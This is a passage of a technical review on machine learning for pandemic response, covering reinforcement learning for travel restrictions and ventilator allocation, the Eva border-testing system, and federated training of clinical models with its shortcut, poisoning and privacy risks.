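*H2-MARL* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes movement between regions. It makes each township an agent in four Chinese cities, from 27 agents in Ezhou to 167 in Guangzhou. Each agent sets the share of normal trips that people may make from its township to each of the others. The reward penalises both hospital strain and lost mobility. The agents train with a shared critic, then each acts on its own township's data.

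The movement data consist of more than a billion phone records, and the infection data come from health authorities in autumn 2022. The two datasets do not match well, because the phone records date from October 2021 in Guangzhou and June 2023 in the other cities, and the infection figures for Wuxi and Ezhou cover each city's whole province.

Luo and colleagues compared H2-MARL against having no restrictions, three fixed rules, and a single learner that controls the whole city. The table shows one of the fixed rules, which cuts trips to 10% when new cases in a township exceed one per 1,000 residents.

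| City | Policy | Average hospital patients per township | Trips allowed | Days until new cases nearly stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | Fixed rule | 59 | 38% | not reached |
| Guangzhou | Single learner | 25 | 54% | 27 |
| Guangzhou | H2-MARL | 18 | 63% | 25 |
| Wuxi | Fixed rule | 14 | 21% | not reached |
| Wuxi | Single learner | 109 | 46% | 30 |
| Wuxi | H2-MARL | 93 | 56% | 27 |
| Ezhou | Fixed rule | 30 | 47% | 20 |
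| Ezhou | Single learner | 29 | 47% | 23 |
| Ezhou | H2-MARL | 28 | 58% | 24 |

H2-MARL allowed more movement and had fewer patients than the single learner in all four cities. This is better evidence for dividing up control than most of the grid studies offer. But H2-MARL did best on all three measures only in Guangzhou. In Wuxi, the fixed rule left far fewer people in hospital but stopped most travel, and in Ezhou both alternatives in the table were faster.

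The hospital limit is also weaker than it appears. Luo and colleagues set it at 6.92 patients per 1,000 residents, which is China's total number of hospital beds per 1,000 people, as if every bed were free for COVID-19 patients. During training, a run ends with a large penalty only if more than 20% of townships exceed the limit, so 33 townships in Guangzhou could exceed it at once without triggering the penalty.

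### What the weights decide

A weight in the reward often determines the policy. Khatami and Gopalappa ran one version of their model that counted only economic loss and hospital overload. The best policy for a region on its own then let about 79% of the population catch the virus, slowly enough for hospitals to cope. A second version added a cost of $10 billion for each death, and the best policy kept lockdowns of up to 75% in place for the whole simulation.

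Normal output is priced at $100 billion a day, and the strictest lockdown costs $60 billion of that. With each death priced at $10 billion, the lockdown is worthwhile if it prevents six deaths a day. Someone might defend that price per death, or one a thousand times lower, but epidemic data can't settle which is right.

The form of a penalty matters too. Khatami and Gopalappa impose a penalty of $100 billion for each day that hospitals are over capacity, regardless of how far over. When an overload is unavoidable, the first version of their reward gives the learner no incentive that day to keep the number of patients without a bed to ten rather than ten thousand.

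Liu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Empowering Epidemic Response*, review several studies that use fixed weights and warn that fixed weights can hide better compromises. In one of these studies, Khadilkar and colleagues (2020) assign a weight of 1 to each day of lockdown in a region, 1 to each infected person and 2.5 to each death.

Two of the multi-agent studies tried to avoid picking weights by hand. Trott and colleagues gave each government the weight that makes its actual restrictions score best. This allows a fair comparison with past policy, but it infers what a government valued from what it did, when the government may have been misinformed or slow to act. The choice of weight also strongly affects the results. When they multiplied the federal government's priority on health by four, the learned subsidies rose from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion.

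Luo and colleagues calculate their weights from the data with a formula based on entropy, a measure of how evenly values are spread. Hospital strain gets a larger weight than lost mobility if it varies more over time. But how much a quantity varies is a poor guide to how much it matters, since a steady loss of liberty would count for less than a fluctuating one. They call the weights objective, which is true only in the sense that nobody chooses the final numbers.

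Setting the constants also involves value judgements. One constant in H2-MARL controls how quickly the penalty grows with the number of patients. At its standard value, the Guangzhou agents allowed 63% of trips. Doubling the constant makes the penalty grow more slowly, and the agents then allowed 84% of trips, but the number of patients rose by more than half and the city never reached the target for new cases. That target is also a value judgement, since a government willing to accept some infections would not need it.

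### Offering several policies instead of one

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (Chen and Zilka, 2025) trains a single learner with separate scores for infections, deaths and economic loss. The learner looks for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those that cannot improve on one score without getting worse on another. Users weigh the scores after training by stating the outcome they want, and the same trained network produces a policy for it.

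In 50-day simulations of a population modelled on the UK, the learner imposed moderate measures throughout when it balanced infection control against the economy. When it prioritised stopping infections, it imposed strict measures early and eased them as cases fell. When it prioritised the economy, it imposed no restrictions, and infections and deaths were several times higher. Ministers can at least compare these options to see the trade-offs in each.

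Producing the menu of policies still requires some judgements. Chen and Zilka's economic score rates closing society the same as quarantining the infected when 20% of the population has the virus, and they say they did not calibrate it to real costs. The method also doesn't specify who chooses from the menu. If two regions choose different policies, the neighbour can again undo the stricter region's efforts. A menu for several regions would have to show the results of each combination of policies, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of regions.

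### Why a good score is weak evidence

All these studies test their policies in the same kind of simulator used to train them. If the simulator overstates how much closing schools reduces infections, the trained policy will close schools too readily and score higher for doing so.

Trott and colleagues did more than most to check their simulator. They fitted it to data from 2020 and compared its forecasts with the first four months of 2021, using the restrictions actually in place. It accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths. When they changed the assumed effects of restrictions, the learned policies kept their advantage unless the changes were large. Chen and Zilka compared simulated and recorded infections in six countries. Their simulator was far more accurate than two older types of simulator, but its total infections were still off by 29% for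 the UK and 91% for the United States.

Even a perfect match with the past would not confirm the effects of restrictions that no government tried. Trott and colleagues also had the benefit of hindsight, because they used data from the whole year to train policies that start in March 2020. They present their work as a proof of concept and do not endorse using the policies.

People also change their behaviour. In the AI Economist simulator, a given level of restrictions has the same effect on transmission in a third lockdown as in the first. Chen and Zilka assume that everyone complies. In the two-region example, region A needed a 60% cut in contacts. If residents tire of the restrictions and make only three-quarters of that cut, contacts fall by 45%, β is 0.22 instead of 0.16, and the epidemic grows again. People may also stay at home before any order, and a model could then overestimate the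 order's effect.

The last problem is that real figures arrive late and miss many cases, whereas agents in the simulators usually receive the true number of infected people. If infections grow by 20% a day, the current number is about six times the number from ten days earlier.

Khatami and Gopalappa found that a region on its own had to start its lockdown by day 95, when reported cases reached 2.3% of the population and actual infections 3.6%. Starting 15 days later led to 16 days of overloaded hospitals. Their estimate of the gap between reported and actual cases is optimistic because it assumes that health services find every infected person as soon as the incubation period ends.

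Trott and colleagues estimated infections from deaths instead of case counts, assuming that 2% of infected people die. If the true figure were 1%, there would have been twice as many infections as they estimated. H2-MARL's simulator corrects for recent infections that have not yet appeared in the data, but not for cases that are never reported.

Control theory offers ways to act on late and partial data, but a safety layer or runtime shield would have the same difficulty as the agents. It would need to predict hospital admissions several weeks ahead, whereas a shield on a power grid needs to predict only the next few minutes. The effect of the restriction, which is the most important parameter in the epidemic model, is also uncertain.

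### Eva at the Greek border

There is little sign that governments have used these methods, and none of the studies of restrictions described here reports that an official acted on a learned policy. Liu and colleagues searched for studies published between 2020 and July 2025 and reviewed 19, including one on moving ventilators between US states. The only system they describe as deployed is Eva, which selected travellers for testing at the Greek border in 2020. Their search found one study of coordination between regions, the single-learner model of Khatami and Gopalappa, and they mention two multi-agent studies from outside the search. Their review does not rule out other uses, and Mai and colleagues worked with a public health body that they cannot name.

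Eva, which allocated COVID-19 tests to travellers entering Greece, had a much narrower task. When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it had far too few tests for everyone. *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, describes Eva's two goals, which were to find as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible and to keep reliable estimates of infection rates. This section includes Eva as a comparison because a single learner, not a group of agents, allocated tests across all 40 entry points.

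The system worked in a daily cycle:

1. Travellers gave their country, region, age and gender before arrival.
2. Eva sorted them into types and estimated the infection rate of each type from recent test results.
3. It assigned most tests to the types with high estimated rates, and some to types with little data.
4. Laboratories returned the results, and Eva updated its estimates.

This kind of learner is called a contextual bandit. It observes results only for the options it picks, and has to balance using the data it has against gathering more. Penn ASSET's *Targeted COVID-19 Testing at the Greek Border* identifies the main difficulty as a feedback loop in which each day's tests determine the data available later. If Eva had stopped testing travellers from a country with few cases, it could have missed a new outbreak there. The tests in step 3 for traveller types with little data reduced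 that risk.

Greece tested about 17% of an estimated 41,830 arriving households a day, according to Medical Xpress (2021), or roughly 7,100. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues described Eva, the reinforcement learning system used to target the tests, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2021). Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on epidemiological measures, such as a country's reported cases, according to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021).

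Greece had no comparison border where travellers were tested at random, so these figures are estimates based on real test results. Suppose 1,000 travellers of one type have an infection rate of 2%, 1,000 of another have a rate of 0.2%, and there are 300 tests. Random testing would give each type about 150 tests and find 3.3 cases on average. Giving the first type 240 tests and the second 60 would find an average of 4.9, about one and a half times as many. The same calculation works for real data once the infection rate of each type is known from the tests. It is least certain for types that Eva rarely tested.

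Eva's results also gave early warning of rising infections abroad. Greece used them to decide which countries to put on a "grey list". Travellers from those countries needed a negative test before coming. Nature Asia reports that listing countries early kept out an estimated 6.7% more infected travellers in the peak season.

Most infected travellers probably still got through. Even with tests that never miss a case, randomly testing 17% of arrivals would find about 17% of infections, and Eva's 1.85-fold improvement would raise that to about 31%. Eva made better use of scarce tests, but this doesn't show that it could control an epidemic.

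It was also far easier to check that Eva performed this smaller task reliably. Each test measured what Eva had to predict, so its designers could compare estimates with results throughout the summer. Testing a traveller from Belgium does not change the infection rate in Belgium, so the designers could train Eva without simulating the whole epidemic. There were no other learners whose changing behaviour could make its estimates wrong. The main limit was the number of available tests, which staff could count.

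Its mistakes also did limited harm. A bad choice wasted a test or missed a case that random testing might have missed as well, and officials could return to random testing the next day. A bad lockdown policy can close a region for weeks or fill its hospitals, and by the time the mistake shows up in the data, the people who will need hospital beds next week are already infected.

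## Sharing ventilators and supplies in a pandemic

Restrictions slow an epidemic, but hospitals can still run out of equipment. In the spring of 2020, American states bid against one another and against the federal government for ventilators, the machines that pump oxygen into failing lungs. Medical Xpress (2020) quotes New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo: "It's like being on eBay with 50 other states bidding on a ventilator." The federal emergency agency, FEMA, held back about 9,000 ventilators while officials worked out where the need was greatest.

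Sharing ventilators can help because infections peak in different places in different weeks, so one state may have idle ventilators while another has none left. But a transfer takes days. If the number of patients grows by 20% a day, a state needs 73% more ventilators after three days, so the sender has to ship them before the shortage appears. A state that lends its idle ventilators may also need them itself a week later.

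### One planner for fifty states

Bednarski, Singh and Jones (2020), in *On collaborative reinforcement learning to optimize the redistribution of critical medical supplies*, simulated a system that moves ventilators between US states from March to August 2020. Each day, a neural network predicts how many ventilators each state will need in three days. A second program compares the predictions with each state's stock and orders transfers, which arrive two to four days later. No new ventilators enter the simulation. The score is the total ventilator shortage, summed across states and days.

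One planner decides for all the states, so they are not agents, despite the word "collaborative" in the title. The simulation assumes that every participating state shares its data and sends whatever the planner orders.

A planner trained by Q-learning cut simulated ventilator shortages by an average of 78.74% with five randomly chosen states and 93.50% with all 50, compared with every state keeping its initial stock. Q-learning keeps a table of how well each action is likely to turn out. Because sharing doesn't add ventilators, the 50-state result means that the simulated states together had nearly enough, but in the wrong places. The five-state results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points, because a few small states cannot cover a large state's shortage.

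A simple rule that sends spare ventilators first to the state with the largest predicted need is a harder baseline to beat than no exchange. This rule did better than Q-learning with five states, but Q-learning did better in the larger simulations. The reduction from value iteration, another reinforcement learning method, fell from 73% with five states to 23% with 50, according to AI-SCHOLAR's *Respond To Pandemic Emergencies!*.

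Good forecasts probably mattered a lot too. The neural network's typical error was about 105 ventilators a day, compared with 1,186 for a forecast that assumed demand would stay the same for three days. All the planners used the same forecasts, so comparing them doesn't separate the value of forecasting from the value of learning.

The stock figures are also rough. Nobody tracked ventilators by state, so Bednarski and colleagues used the number of intensive-care beds for COVID-19 patients instead. The demand data came mainly from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington.

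### Several agents, but nothing to ship

*Reinforcement learning based framework for COVID-19 resource allocation* (Zong and Luo, 2022) trains four agents, one each for Arizona, California, Nevada and Utah. Every week for 20 weeks, each agent picks one of five lockdown levels for its state. These levels are the "resources" in the title, and no equipment moves between states. In a second experiment, each type of location in each state, such as schools or restaurants, has its own agent.

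Zong and Luo studied how regions can coordinate restrictions, not how they can share supplies. Their agents are trained to limit economic loss while keeping the number of critically ill patients below hospital capacity. During training, a critic learns which of the other agents' observations and actions matter to each agent. This method learned faster than an earlier one and ended with a higher reward. Zong and Luo adjusted their simulator to match the timing of peak deaths in Sweden, which may be a poor guide to Nevada.

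*Hierarchical Multi-agent Model for Reinforced Medical Resource Allocation with Imperfect Information* (2022) is closer to the problem, since it uses several agents to allocate medical resources. However, none of this work is close to use in a hospital. *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (2026) describes the direct use of multi-agent control in safety-critical healthcare networks as "largely unaddressed".

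### Sending on need or keeping a reserve

A team at Washington University in St. Louis studied whether owners should hold some ventilators back. *Machine learning can help optimize medical resource sharing in a crisis* (Koziatek, 2024) describes the study, which appeared in the *Annals of Operations Research*. The team used real data on ventilator needs across the United States during three weeks early in the pandemic. Again, a single learner made the decisions. Its reward improved when it reduced unmet demand, the distance ventilators travelled and the number of shipments.

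In some cases, sending ventilators purely by need, which the team calls "just ship", worked better than letting hospitals keep a core stock. Koziatek doesn't give the size of the difference. Three weeks may also be too short for a fair test, because a reserve helps a hospital only when that hospital reaches its own peak.

The team prefers learning to conventional optimisation because a trained agent can handle new conditions without solving the problem again. That seems a small advantage when decisions are daily and there are hours to compute each one. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of the field, also notes that robust optimisation, which allows for forecast errors, did better than learning in some studies of epidemic resources.

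Reserves are a problem for agents with separate interests. Suppose three hospitals have 20 ventilators each. Hospital A has 10 patients who need one, B has 12 and C has 30. Together they have enough, with 60 ventilators for 52 patients. But a ventilator sent away takes three days to come back, and A and B each face a 10% chance that six more patients arrive in that time, so each keeps six spare. A sends four and B sends two, which leaves four patients at C without a ventilator while 12 go unused at A and B.

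If A and B each sent two more ventilators, C could treat everyone. A and B would then have four spare each, and a surge at either would leave two of its patients without a ventilator. The table gives the expected number of patients who go without.

| Reserve | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six each at A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Four each at A and B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

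An agent rewarded only for A's patients would learn to keep six, because sending two more adds 0.2 to A's expected shortage without benefiting A. If all the agents share a reward that counts patients at every hospital, the best choice is to keep four.

A designer can give simulated hospitals a shared reward, but a real hospital may still refuse because its managers are responsible for their own patients. They may also doubt C's figures, since a hospital that receives ventilators according to its stated need has a reason to overstate that need. And they have no assurance that C will help when their own cases peak.

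Self-interest can favour sharing if the hospitals run short at different times. If each of the three is equally likely to be in C's position, the smaller reserves cut each hospital's expected shortage from 1.33 patients to 0.13. Each hospital therefore has reason to agree to share in advance, but little reason to keep the agreement once its own peak has passed.

The US government used this insurance argument in April 2020 to promote a voluntary exchange, the Dynamic Ventilator Reserve. According to the White House's *With Excess National Supply*, hospitals offered a percentage of the ventilators they expected to have spare over the next week. Government economists calculated that offering 15% would keep the network supplied without using the federal stockpile. This was not a hard case, because they also projected that national supply would be at least 2.1 times demand at the peak.

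Another way to persuade owners is to promise compensation. Indiana CTSI, a medical research institute, describes a plan to move hospital equipment, much of it probably to New York City. The state would return each item or pay for a replacement, though payment wouldn't help a patient who needed the item in the meantime.

The Washington University team suggested that a national authority could run such a system in an emergency. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has been developing a model for redistributing medical supplies since August 2023. But HHS's *Emergency Inventory Redistribution Model* describes it as linear programming, a conventional optimisation method, and gives no implementation date. The department classifies the model as neither safety-impacting nor rights-impacting, which seems hard to reconcile with its purpose if officials act on its results.

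### What a shortage total misses

A 93.5% cut in the total shortage could leave all the remaining shortage in one state. A planner that minimises the total may also take both ventilators from a small rural hospital because the hospital probably won't need them. If a patient there then needs one, the nearest replacement may be three days away.

Requiring a minimum stock at each site prevents the planner from shipping away too many of its ventilators. This is one of the easier safety limits to enforce, because the planner can count ventilators and reject any shipment that would leave too few. Enforcing a voltage limit, by contrast, requires predicting how the grid will behave. Choosing the minimum stock is harder, because ventilators held in reserve at one site can't be used elsewhere.

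Mehrotra, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing*, put reserves into a planning model that involves no learning. A central agency moves ventilators between states, but each state limits what it releases:

release ≤ stock left − (1 − τ) × starting stock − ρ × patients

Here τ (tau) is the share a state is willing to lend from its starting stock, and ρ (rho) measures the state's caution. Suppose a state starts with 1,000 ventilators, has 200 patients who need one, and sets τ at 0.5 and ρ at 1.5. It has 800 idle ventilators but will release at most 100, because the formula subtracts one reserve based on its starting stock and another based on its number of patients.

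States also had to keep ventilators for patients without COVID-19. In the model, FEMA's stockpile of 20,000 was nearly sufficient if states reserved less than 60% of their own ventilators for these patients. If they reserved more than 75%, shortages followed, and in the most extreme case the country was 2,700 ventilators short on the worst day. The number of ventilators states reserve can therefore matter as much as how the rest are distributed.

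Reallocating ventilators already in use is a harder decision, because moving one from a patient with poor chances of survival to a patient with better ones may reduce total deaths but will probably kill the first patient. CIDRAP's *Only half of US states have ventilator allocation guidelines* (2023) reports that 22 of 26 state guidelines for adults address withdrawing ventilators during a shortage. New York's protocol sets out when to withdraw them, while Maryland's has no mechanism for doing so.

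### Fairness in rationing

When sharing fails, hospitals have to ration ventilators. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, Li, Mao and colleagues trained a program to decide each day which patients receive one. The program is one agent rather than several, but it includes limits that are missing from the sharing studies.

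The data are 11,773 intensive-care admissions at Northwestern Medicine, a group of hospitals around Chicago, between March 2020 and January 2023. Every patient received a ventilator, and only 12% had COVID-19. Li and colleagues trained the program on the first 5,455 admissions and tested it on the last 5,271. They created an artificial shortage by limiting the supply to 40 ventilators, when peak demand was 85.

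The program cannot choose an action that allocates more ventilators than exist or takes one from a patient who still needs it. Each day, it estimates how much each new patient would benefit and gives the ventilators not already in use to those with the highest estimates.

Fairness between racial and ethnic groups is only a penalty in the reward:

reward = survivors − deaths − 0.1 × ventilators in use − 1,000 × gap

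The gap compares each group's share of the patients who need ventilators with its share of those who get them, and is zero when the two match. If two groups each make up half of the patients but receive 55% and 45% of the ventilators, the gap is about 0.005. Multiplying it by the weight of 1,000 gives a penalty of about 5, the same as for five deaths. Li and colleagues chose this weight by trying different values and stopping where more fairness began to reduce survival.

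They measure fairness in the test by the parity ratio, which is the lowest group's rate of receiving ventilators divided by the highest group's. They give survival as a percentage of the number of patients who survive when there is no shortage.

| Rule | Survival | Parity ratio | Black patients given a ventilator | White patients given a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75% | 97% | 76% | 76% |
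| Severity of organ failure | 81% | 92% | 74% | 79% |
| Severity, other illnesses and age | 82% | 91% | 74% | 79% |
| Learned, no fairness penalty | 85% | 87% | 72% | 84% |
| Learned, with fairness penalty | 85% | 95% | 80% | 83% |

The fair version's survival rate was 3.4 percentage points higher than that of the best existing rule. If the test patients had the same death rate as the whole dataset, that is about 135 more survivors in 15 months. The fairness penalty did not reduce survival.

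Without the penalty, the learned policy had a wider gap between Black and White patients than any existing rule in the table. Length of treatment may partly explain this, since a policy can treat more people by choosing those who need ventilators for less time. White patients needed them for 4.3 days on average and Black patients for 5.9. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hispanic patients needed ventilators longest and still received them 82% of the time.

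When Li and colleagues lifted the ban on withdrawal and let the program reassign ventilators every day, survival under the fair version rose from 85.4% to 90.5%, or roughly 200 more survivors. They leave the choice of whether to allow withdrawal to doctors and others with a stake in the decision. Using total shortage as the measure would have settled the question in favour of withdrawal without any discussion.

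The parity ratio is a narrow measure of fairness. It compares the rates at which groups receive ventilators, not their survival rates, and it leaves out the 7% of patients who belong to none of the four groups in the study. The patient data also include race and ethnicity, so the program may reach its target by using a patient's race directly. Many people would object to that even if the overall rates were equal.

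A deeper problem is that the records contain no patient who needed a ventilator and was refused one, so the main test assumes that all such patients die at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the true death rate can't be estimated precisely, and they also tested lower rates. The program's lead over the best existing rule shrank from 2.1 percentage points when every refused patient dies to 0.2 when one in ten does. These tests vary the overall risk, but they can't show which patients would have survived without a ventilator, and a good rationing policy depends on knowing that.

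Running the program in shadow mode would not fill this gap, because the patients it would have refused would still get ventilators. An experiment that withheld available ventilators would be unethical. But some existing rules break ties by lottery. If a hospital ever has to hold such a lottery in a real shortage, comparing the patients who won with those who lost would provide the missing evidence.

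## Hospitals that train a diagnostic model together

A hospital that can predict which patients will need a ventilator the next day has more time to find one. Training a model to predict this takes many patient records, and early in the COVID-19 pandemic few hospitals had enough cases of their own. Privacy laws and contracts often stop hospitals from pooling their records. Federated learning avoids this problem because the hospitals exchange only updates to a shared model.

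### Averaging the updates

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. In each round of federated learning, each hospital adjusts the current weights using its own records. A central server then averages the results, giving more weight to hospitals with more data. The next round starts from that average.

If three hospitals have n₁, n₂ and n₃ cases, and their training gives a particular weight the values w₁, w₂ and w₃, its new value is:

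new w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Suppose training sets one of the model's weights to 0.2 at hospital A, which has 1,000 cases, 0.5 at B, which has 600, and 0.9 at C, which has 400. Averaging these values in proportion to case counts gives (200 + 300 + 360) / 2,000 = 0.43, while a plain average would give 0.53. If the hospitals have very different patients, training changes their weights in different ways, and the average may not suit any of them.

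Whoever runs the server has a lot of control, and training stops if the server fails. *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues, 2021) removes the permanent server. Instead, the members elect one of themselves to do the averaging, and the role passes between them during training. A blockchain, here a shared ledger open only to approved members, handles admissions and elections.

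Doing without a fixed server has drawbacks too. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, kept one for their platform, FLIP. A fixed server keeps the record of what each hospital approved in one place and gives small hospitals less software to run. Patient records stay inside the hospital with or without a fixed server.

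### EXAM: 20 institutions predict oxygen needs

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes a model called EXAM, which 20 institutions on four continents trained together. The chip company NVIDIA organised the study. The data were 16,148 emergency-department cases, including patients who tested negative for the virus. EXAM uses a patient's first chest X-ray and about 20 other values, such as age, vital signs and blood tests, to predict the most intensive oxygen treatment the patient will receive within 24 and 72 hours. Its scale runs from 0 for no extra oxygen, through 0.75 for a ventilator, to 1 for death.

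The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. For the 24-hour prediction, models trained at one institution averaged 0.795 on that institution's own test patients and 0.667 across all institutions' test patients. EXAM averaged 0.920. Single-site models trained on more data tended to do better at other institutions, but the correlation was only moderate (0.43), so the variety of patients probably mattered as well as their number.

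Dayan and colleagues then tested EXAM at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not helped train it. Its average AUC was 0.944 at 24 hours and 0.924 at 72 hours. At the largest of the three, EXAM flagged 95% of the patients who were on a ventilator or dead within 24 hours, and wrongly flagged about 12% of the rest. If 20 patients in 1,000 had that outcome, it would find 19 of them and raise about 116 false alarms. These flags could help staff decide whom to watch closely, but not whom to put on a ventilator.

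These three hospitals had ties to the hospitals that supplied the training data. The ethics board of the Mass General Brigham hospital group covered all three and five of the training hospitals. The researchers also used that group's data to scale the inputs for every site. A test at an outside hospital in Brazil or Thailand would have been stronger evidence that EXAM works anywhere.

### Swarm learning on blood samples

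Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues tested their method on measurements of gene activity in more than 16,400 blood samples from 127 studies, and on about 95,000 chest X-rays. The tasks included detecting leukaemia, tuberculosis and COVID-19.

In the main COVID-19 test, six medical centres each contributed 80% of their samples for training and 20% for a common test. The joint model had a higher AUC than any centre's own model, and it could classify patients across centres, which the single-centre models could not do. It also did well in a smaller test that used three centres for training and a fourth only for testing. In the leukaemia tests, a model trained on all the data in one place was at best slightly better than the joint model.

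The study used data from real patients, but all the "centres" were programs running on two servers, so it did not test slow connections, incompatible hospital computers or a dishonest member. EXAM trained across real institutions, though it too made its predictions on past cases rather than during care.

### Why agreement between hospitals is not proof

High scores were common in early COVID-19 research. Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, searched for models that detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020, and 62 passed their screening for relevance and quality. None of the models in those 62 studies had potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

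In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) showed how such a model can go wrong. They trained X-ray models in the same way as several published ones. The 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, and the 408 images with it came from scientific papers and websites. Any difference between the two sources therefore perfectly separated the images with COVID-19 from those without it. The models scored well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

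DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that the models used the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, as well as the edges of the image. Swapping these letters between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

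Joint training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because each hospital can supply X-rays of both sick and healthy patients taken on the same machines, but the proportions can still differ between hospitals. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays, with COVID-19 in 900 of A's and 100 of B's. A model that uses only the hospital's markings to label all of A's X-rays "COVID-19" and all of B's "healthy" is right 90% of the time at both.

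Measuring the AUC separately at each hospital would reveal this shortcut. All of A's images carry the same markings, so the model could not rank A's patients and its AUC there would be 0.5. EXAM's high average AUC within hospitals is therefore good evidence that it did not rely on recognising the hospital.

Shortcuts that work in every hospital are harder to find. Staff often X-ray very sick patients in bed, which gives a different view of the chest from a standing X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise the type of view, and the patient's sex, at new hospitals too. Because hospitals share this practice, a model that treats a bedside X-ray as a sign of COVID-19 could score well at 20 hospitals and at an outside one, then fail when a hospital changes its routine.

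EXAM has a related weakness because it learned from the oxygen that patients received, which was not always what they needed. Dayan and colleagues note that early in the pandemic many patients got high-flow oxygen as a precaution. Adding more hospitals with the same practice would make the model better at predicting how much oxygen patients are given, but not necessarily how much they need.

Joint training can also make faults harder to investigate, because nobody can look at all the images. Dayan and colleagues could examine EXAM's mistakes in detail only at the largest outside test hospital, where they found missing data and a blurred X-ray. Garcia-Dias and colleagues describe a bug in their example software that fed a model X-rays turned sideways, which lowered every score but produced no error message.

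### How far it has come by 2026

The evidence for joint training is now fairly strong. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies. Jointly trained models were more accurate than single-site models in 83% of comparisons. Models trained on pooled records outperformed joint models in 78% of comparisons of accuracy and a similar measure for images, but in only 51% of comparisons of AUC. Accuracy depends on the cut-off above which a score counts as positive, while AUC depends only on how patients are ranked. A hospital that adopts a joint model may therefore need to set its own cut-off.

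Use in hospitals is much rarer. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a review of 107 healthcare studies in which only ten reported deployment in real clinical settings. "Deployment" can mean only that the training software runs inside hospitals, even if no doctor uses the resulting model. The table gives their account of five projects.

| Project | Hospitals or sites with the software | Joint training so far |
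|---|---|---|
| FeTS | 71, on six continents | 6,314 real cases, at all 71 sites |
| RACOON | 38, in Germany | 582 real lung scans, at six sites |
| CODA | 8, in Canada | simulated |
| FLA³ | 5, in four countries | real training at two sites, a larger test simulated |
| FLIP | 2, in the UK and Thailand | synthetic X-rays |

In September 2026, seven European hospitals were testing a federated heart-disease platform with real clinical data, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*. None of these accounts describes a jointly trained model that a regulator has approved for diagnosing patients. EXAM had no approval when Dayan and colleagues published it, and they limited it to research. Approved products may exist, since manufacturers don't always publish how they trained a model, but the public record consists mostly of research and trials.

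### Faulty and malicious updates

The averaging formula has no protection against a bad value. If hospital C in the earlier example sends 9 instead of 0.9, the new weight is 2.05 instead of 0.43. C could also raise its share of the average from 20% to 71% by reporting 4,000 cases instead of its actual 400.

One safeguard is to cap how far a hospital can move a weight in a single round, but an attacker could stay under the cap and make a small change in each of 200 rounds, the number that EXAM used. Another is to use the median of the hospitals' values, which the swarm software offers as an option. The median of 0.2, 0.5 and 9 is 0.5, so C's error has no effect. But the median would also be 0.5 if C had sent its correct value of 0.9, so that value would have had no more influence than the error. If C is a children's hospital, the median may remove what the model most needed to learn from it.

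Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues say their blockchain gives robust protection against dishonest participants. The blockchain can keep strangers out and record who took part, but it can't show that an approved member's update came from correctly labelled patient data. To check that, the other hospitals have to test the merged model on their own patients with and without the suspect update.

The central server can also be a threat. Garcia-Dias and colleagues report an August 2026 security warning about the federated-learning software in MONAI, a medical-imaging toolkit that works with six of the main federated-learning systems. An attacker who took over the server could run programs on the hospitals' computers. Hospitals therefore need to restrict what the server can make their computers do, even if they trust the organisation that runs it.

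### The price of privacy

*Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that model updates can leak information even when records stay inside the hospital, and Dayan and colleagues cite work that reconstructed training images from updates. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues therefore go too far in stating that their method "completely fulfils" confidentiality rules by design.

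With differential privacy, a hospital limits the effect of any one patient on its update and then adds enough random noise to hide that effect. More noise gives better protection and a less accurate model. Accuracy is likely to suffer most at small hospitals, because one patient among 86 changes an update far more than one among 5,000 and so takes more noise to hide.

Dayan and colleagues tried a milder measure, in which each hospital sent only the largest 25% of its changes, and EXAM performed about as well. This gives an eavesdropper less information, but without noise it carries no formal privacy guarantee. Encryption that lets the server add up updates without reading them should preserve accuracy, though with larger messages and slower training. It also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates, which makes faulty ones harder to detect.

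No standard figure exists for how much privacy protection reduces a model's accuracy. After 8,149 comparisons, Diniz and colleagues still asked researchers to report privacy and performance together in a consistent way. A consortium therefore has to measure the loss on its own model, at each hospital, before choosing how much noise to add.

### A minimum standard at every hospital

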